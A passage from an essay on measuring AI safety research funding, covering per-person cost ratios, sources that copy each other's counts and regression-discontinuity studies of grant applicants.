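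The lower figures in the table aren't the true gap either, because they correct the funding only for interpretability, and the genealogy is missing grants for other topics too. If finding those grants doubled the field's total, every gap in the table would double. The genealogy's figure is a useful sign that its grant list is incomplete, but it can't show that interpretability is underfunded.

### Half a million dollars per person

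Manifund's summer 2026 figures for funders' giving in 2025 add up to about $554 million. That money and McAleese's 1,100 people belong to different sets of organisations, so dividing one by the other doesn't give the cost of employing a safety researcher. The result, roughly $500,000 per person, could easily be mistaken for that cost.

At least 245 of the 1,100 people counted work for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or one of three government bodies, and Manifund's total does not include those organizations' staff costs. Excluding these people raises the result to about $650,000 per person. The total does include BlueDot's three-year, $25.6 million grant, although the headcount leaves out BlueDot's staff. Grants also pay for computing, events and stipends for fellows, most of whom are not on the staff list.

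Funding per person varies widely under reasonable estimates of the money and the number of people. For example, if one year's work is funded with $300 million to $600 million and involves 1,100 to 3,000 people, depending on how many academics and fellows are counted, funding per person could be anywhere from $100,000 to about $545,000.

| | 1,100 people | 3,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $273,000 each | $100,000 each |
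| $600 million | $545,000 each | $200,000 each |

The highest result is more than five times the lowest, so a donor who used this ratio to estimate how many researchers $10 million would support for a year could get anything from 18 to 100.

Dividing each organisation's audited spending by its average staff in the same year would be much more reliable. Compilers could do this for 20 or 30 nonprofits and publish the median and range, but they would still need accurate staff numbers. Dividing the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's budget of about $7.5 million by the 5 FTEs in McAleese's non-technical table gives $1.5 million per person, probably because the 5 is too low. The average would also include rent and directors' salaries, so it wouldn't show what one more researcher would cost.

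### When agreement between sources means little

The genealogy counts 24 organisations founded in 2024, which it calls a record year, and 7 in 2025. McAleese's two tables contain 26 and 7. According to its methods section, the genealogy took its list of new organisations from McAleese's analysis of the field's growth on the EA Forum, so the close match doesn't independently confirm either count.

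The genealogy therefore has the same limits as his list, which stops in September 2025 and probably lacks some groups that were only a few months old at the time. The rest of the genealogy runs to June 2026, so a reader could easily take the drop from 24 to 7 as a real slowdown.

If three compilers each got one founding year in five wrong and worked independently, all three would be wrong about the same organisation 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the second and third instead copied the first, all three would be wrong 20% of the time, and their entries would always match.

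Grant databases can draw on one another. Manifund lists the Donations List Website as one of Trace's sources, so a grant that appears in both Trace and the website may rest on a single entry typed years ago. A joined dataset should record each source and where that source got its information. Two rows that lead back to the same list should count as one piece of evidence.

### What different claims need

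The same dataset can be good enough for one claim and useless for another.

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Open Philanthropy funded research in Bau's lab | A reliable record and a correct match |
| Comparison | Evaluations received more money than interpretability | The same inclusion rule, period and coverage for both topics |
| Neglect | Interpretability receives too little money | A fair comparison that includes companies, and evidence that good work goes unfunded |
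| Cause | Grants led to more interpretability papers | An estimate of what the same researchers would have done without them |

Rejected applications are some of the best evidence on neglect. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications, from 466 institutions in 42 countries, for the first round of its Alignment Project. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. If independent reviewers thought most of the 41 unsuccessful finalists deserved money, and few found it elsewhere, that would support a claim of neglect much better than any ratio of papers to dollars. The number of rejections alone doesn't support that claim, since a funder can receive many weak proposals on a well-funded subject.

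Claims that funding caused a result are the hardest to support. Manifund's list of successful grants includes Neuronpedia, which began as a game and became a set of interpretability tools that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use. The success followed the grant, but the project might have found another donor, and a list of successes leaves out grants that led nowhere.

The Alignment Project's finalists would make a better test. As with MATS applicants, the most useful comparison is between those who narrowly won and those who narrowly lost, known as *regression discontinuity*.

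Comparing winning and losing finalists would require the institute to keep every finalist's score and final decision, because its moderation board may not have followed the scores exactly. Someone would then have to wait several years and record papers, jobs and other funding for both groups, searching equally thoroughly for each. If both groups wrote ten papers each, but the tracker found nine of the winners' and only seven of the losers', the grant would appear to raise output by 29%. This could easily happen, because winners credit the funder in their papers and are easier to find.

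The samples are also small. If the outcome were the share of teams that publish a safety paper within three years, comparing all 60 winners with all 41 losers would give a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. Using only the 20 teams closest to the cutoff on each side would make the comparison fairer but widen the margin to about 31 points. The Long-Term Future Fund had more applicants. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that it accepted half of the applications that passed a first screening, so it made 327 grants and rejected roughly as many applications that passed that screening. If the fund's managers kept their scores, a study of those applicants could detect a much smaller effect.

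Economists and sociologists have done such studies in other fields, and their results give reason not to assume that a grant produces all the work that follows it. In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011) studied applicants to the US National Institutes of Health and found that a standard grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to only about one extra publication over five years, a 7% increase. A likely reason is that many rejected applicants found money elsewhere. Counting all of a winner's papers as the result of the grant would have greatly overstated its effect.

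Grants can matter more for careers. *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared young Dutch researchers with almost identical review scores. Over the next eight years, those just above the funding cutoff received more than twice as much research money as those just below it, partly because those who missed out applied for further grants less often.

*Early-Career Setback and Future Career Impact* (Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang, 2019) found a different pattern among junior scientists in the United States. Applicants who narrowly missed a National Institutes of Health grant were more likely to drop out of the agency's grant system than those who narrowly won one, but those who stayed later wrote more influential papers than the narrow winners. A tracker that followed only the people still working in AI safety would record the influential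 papers but miss the dropouts.
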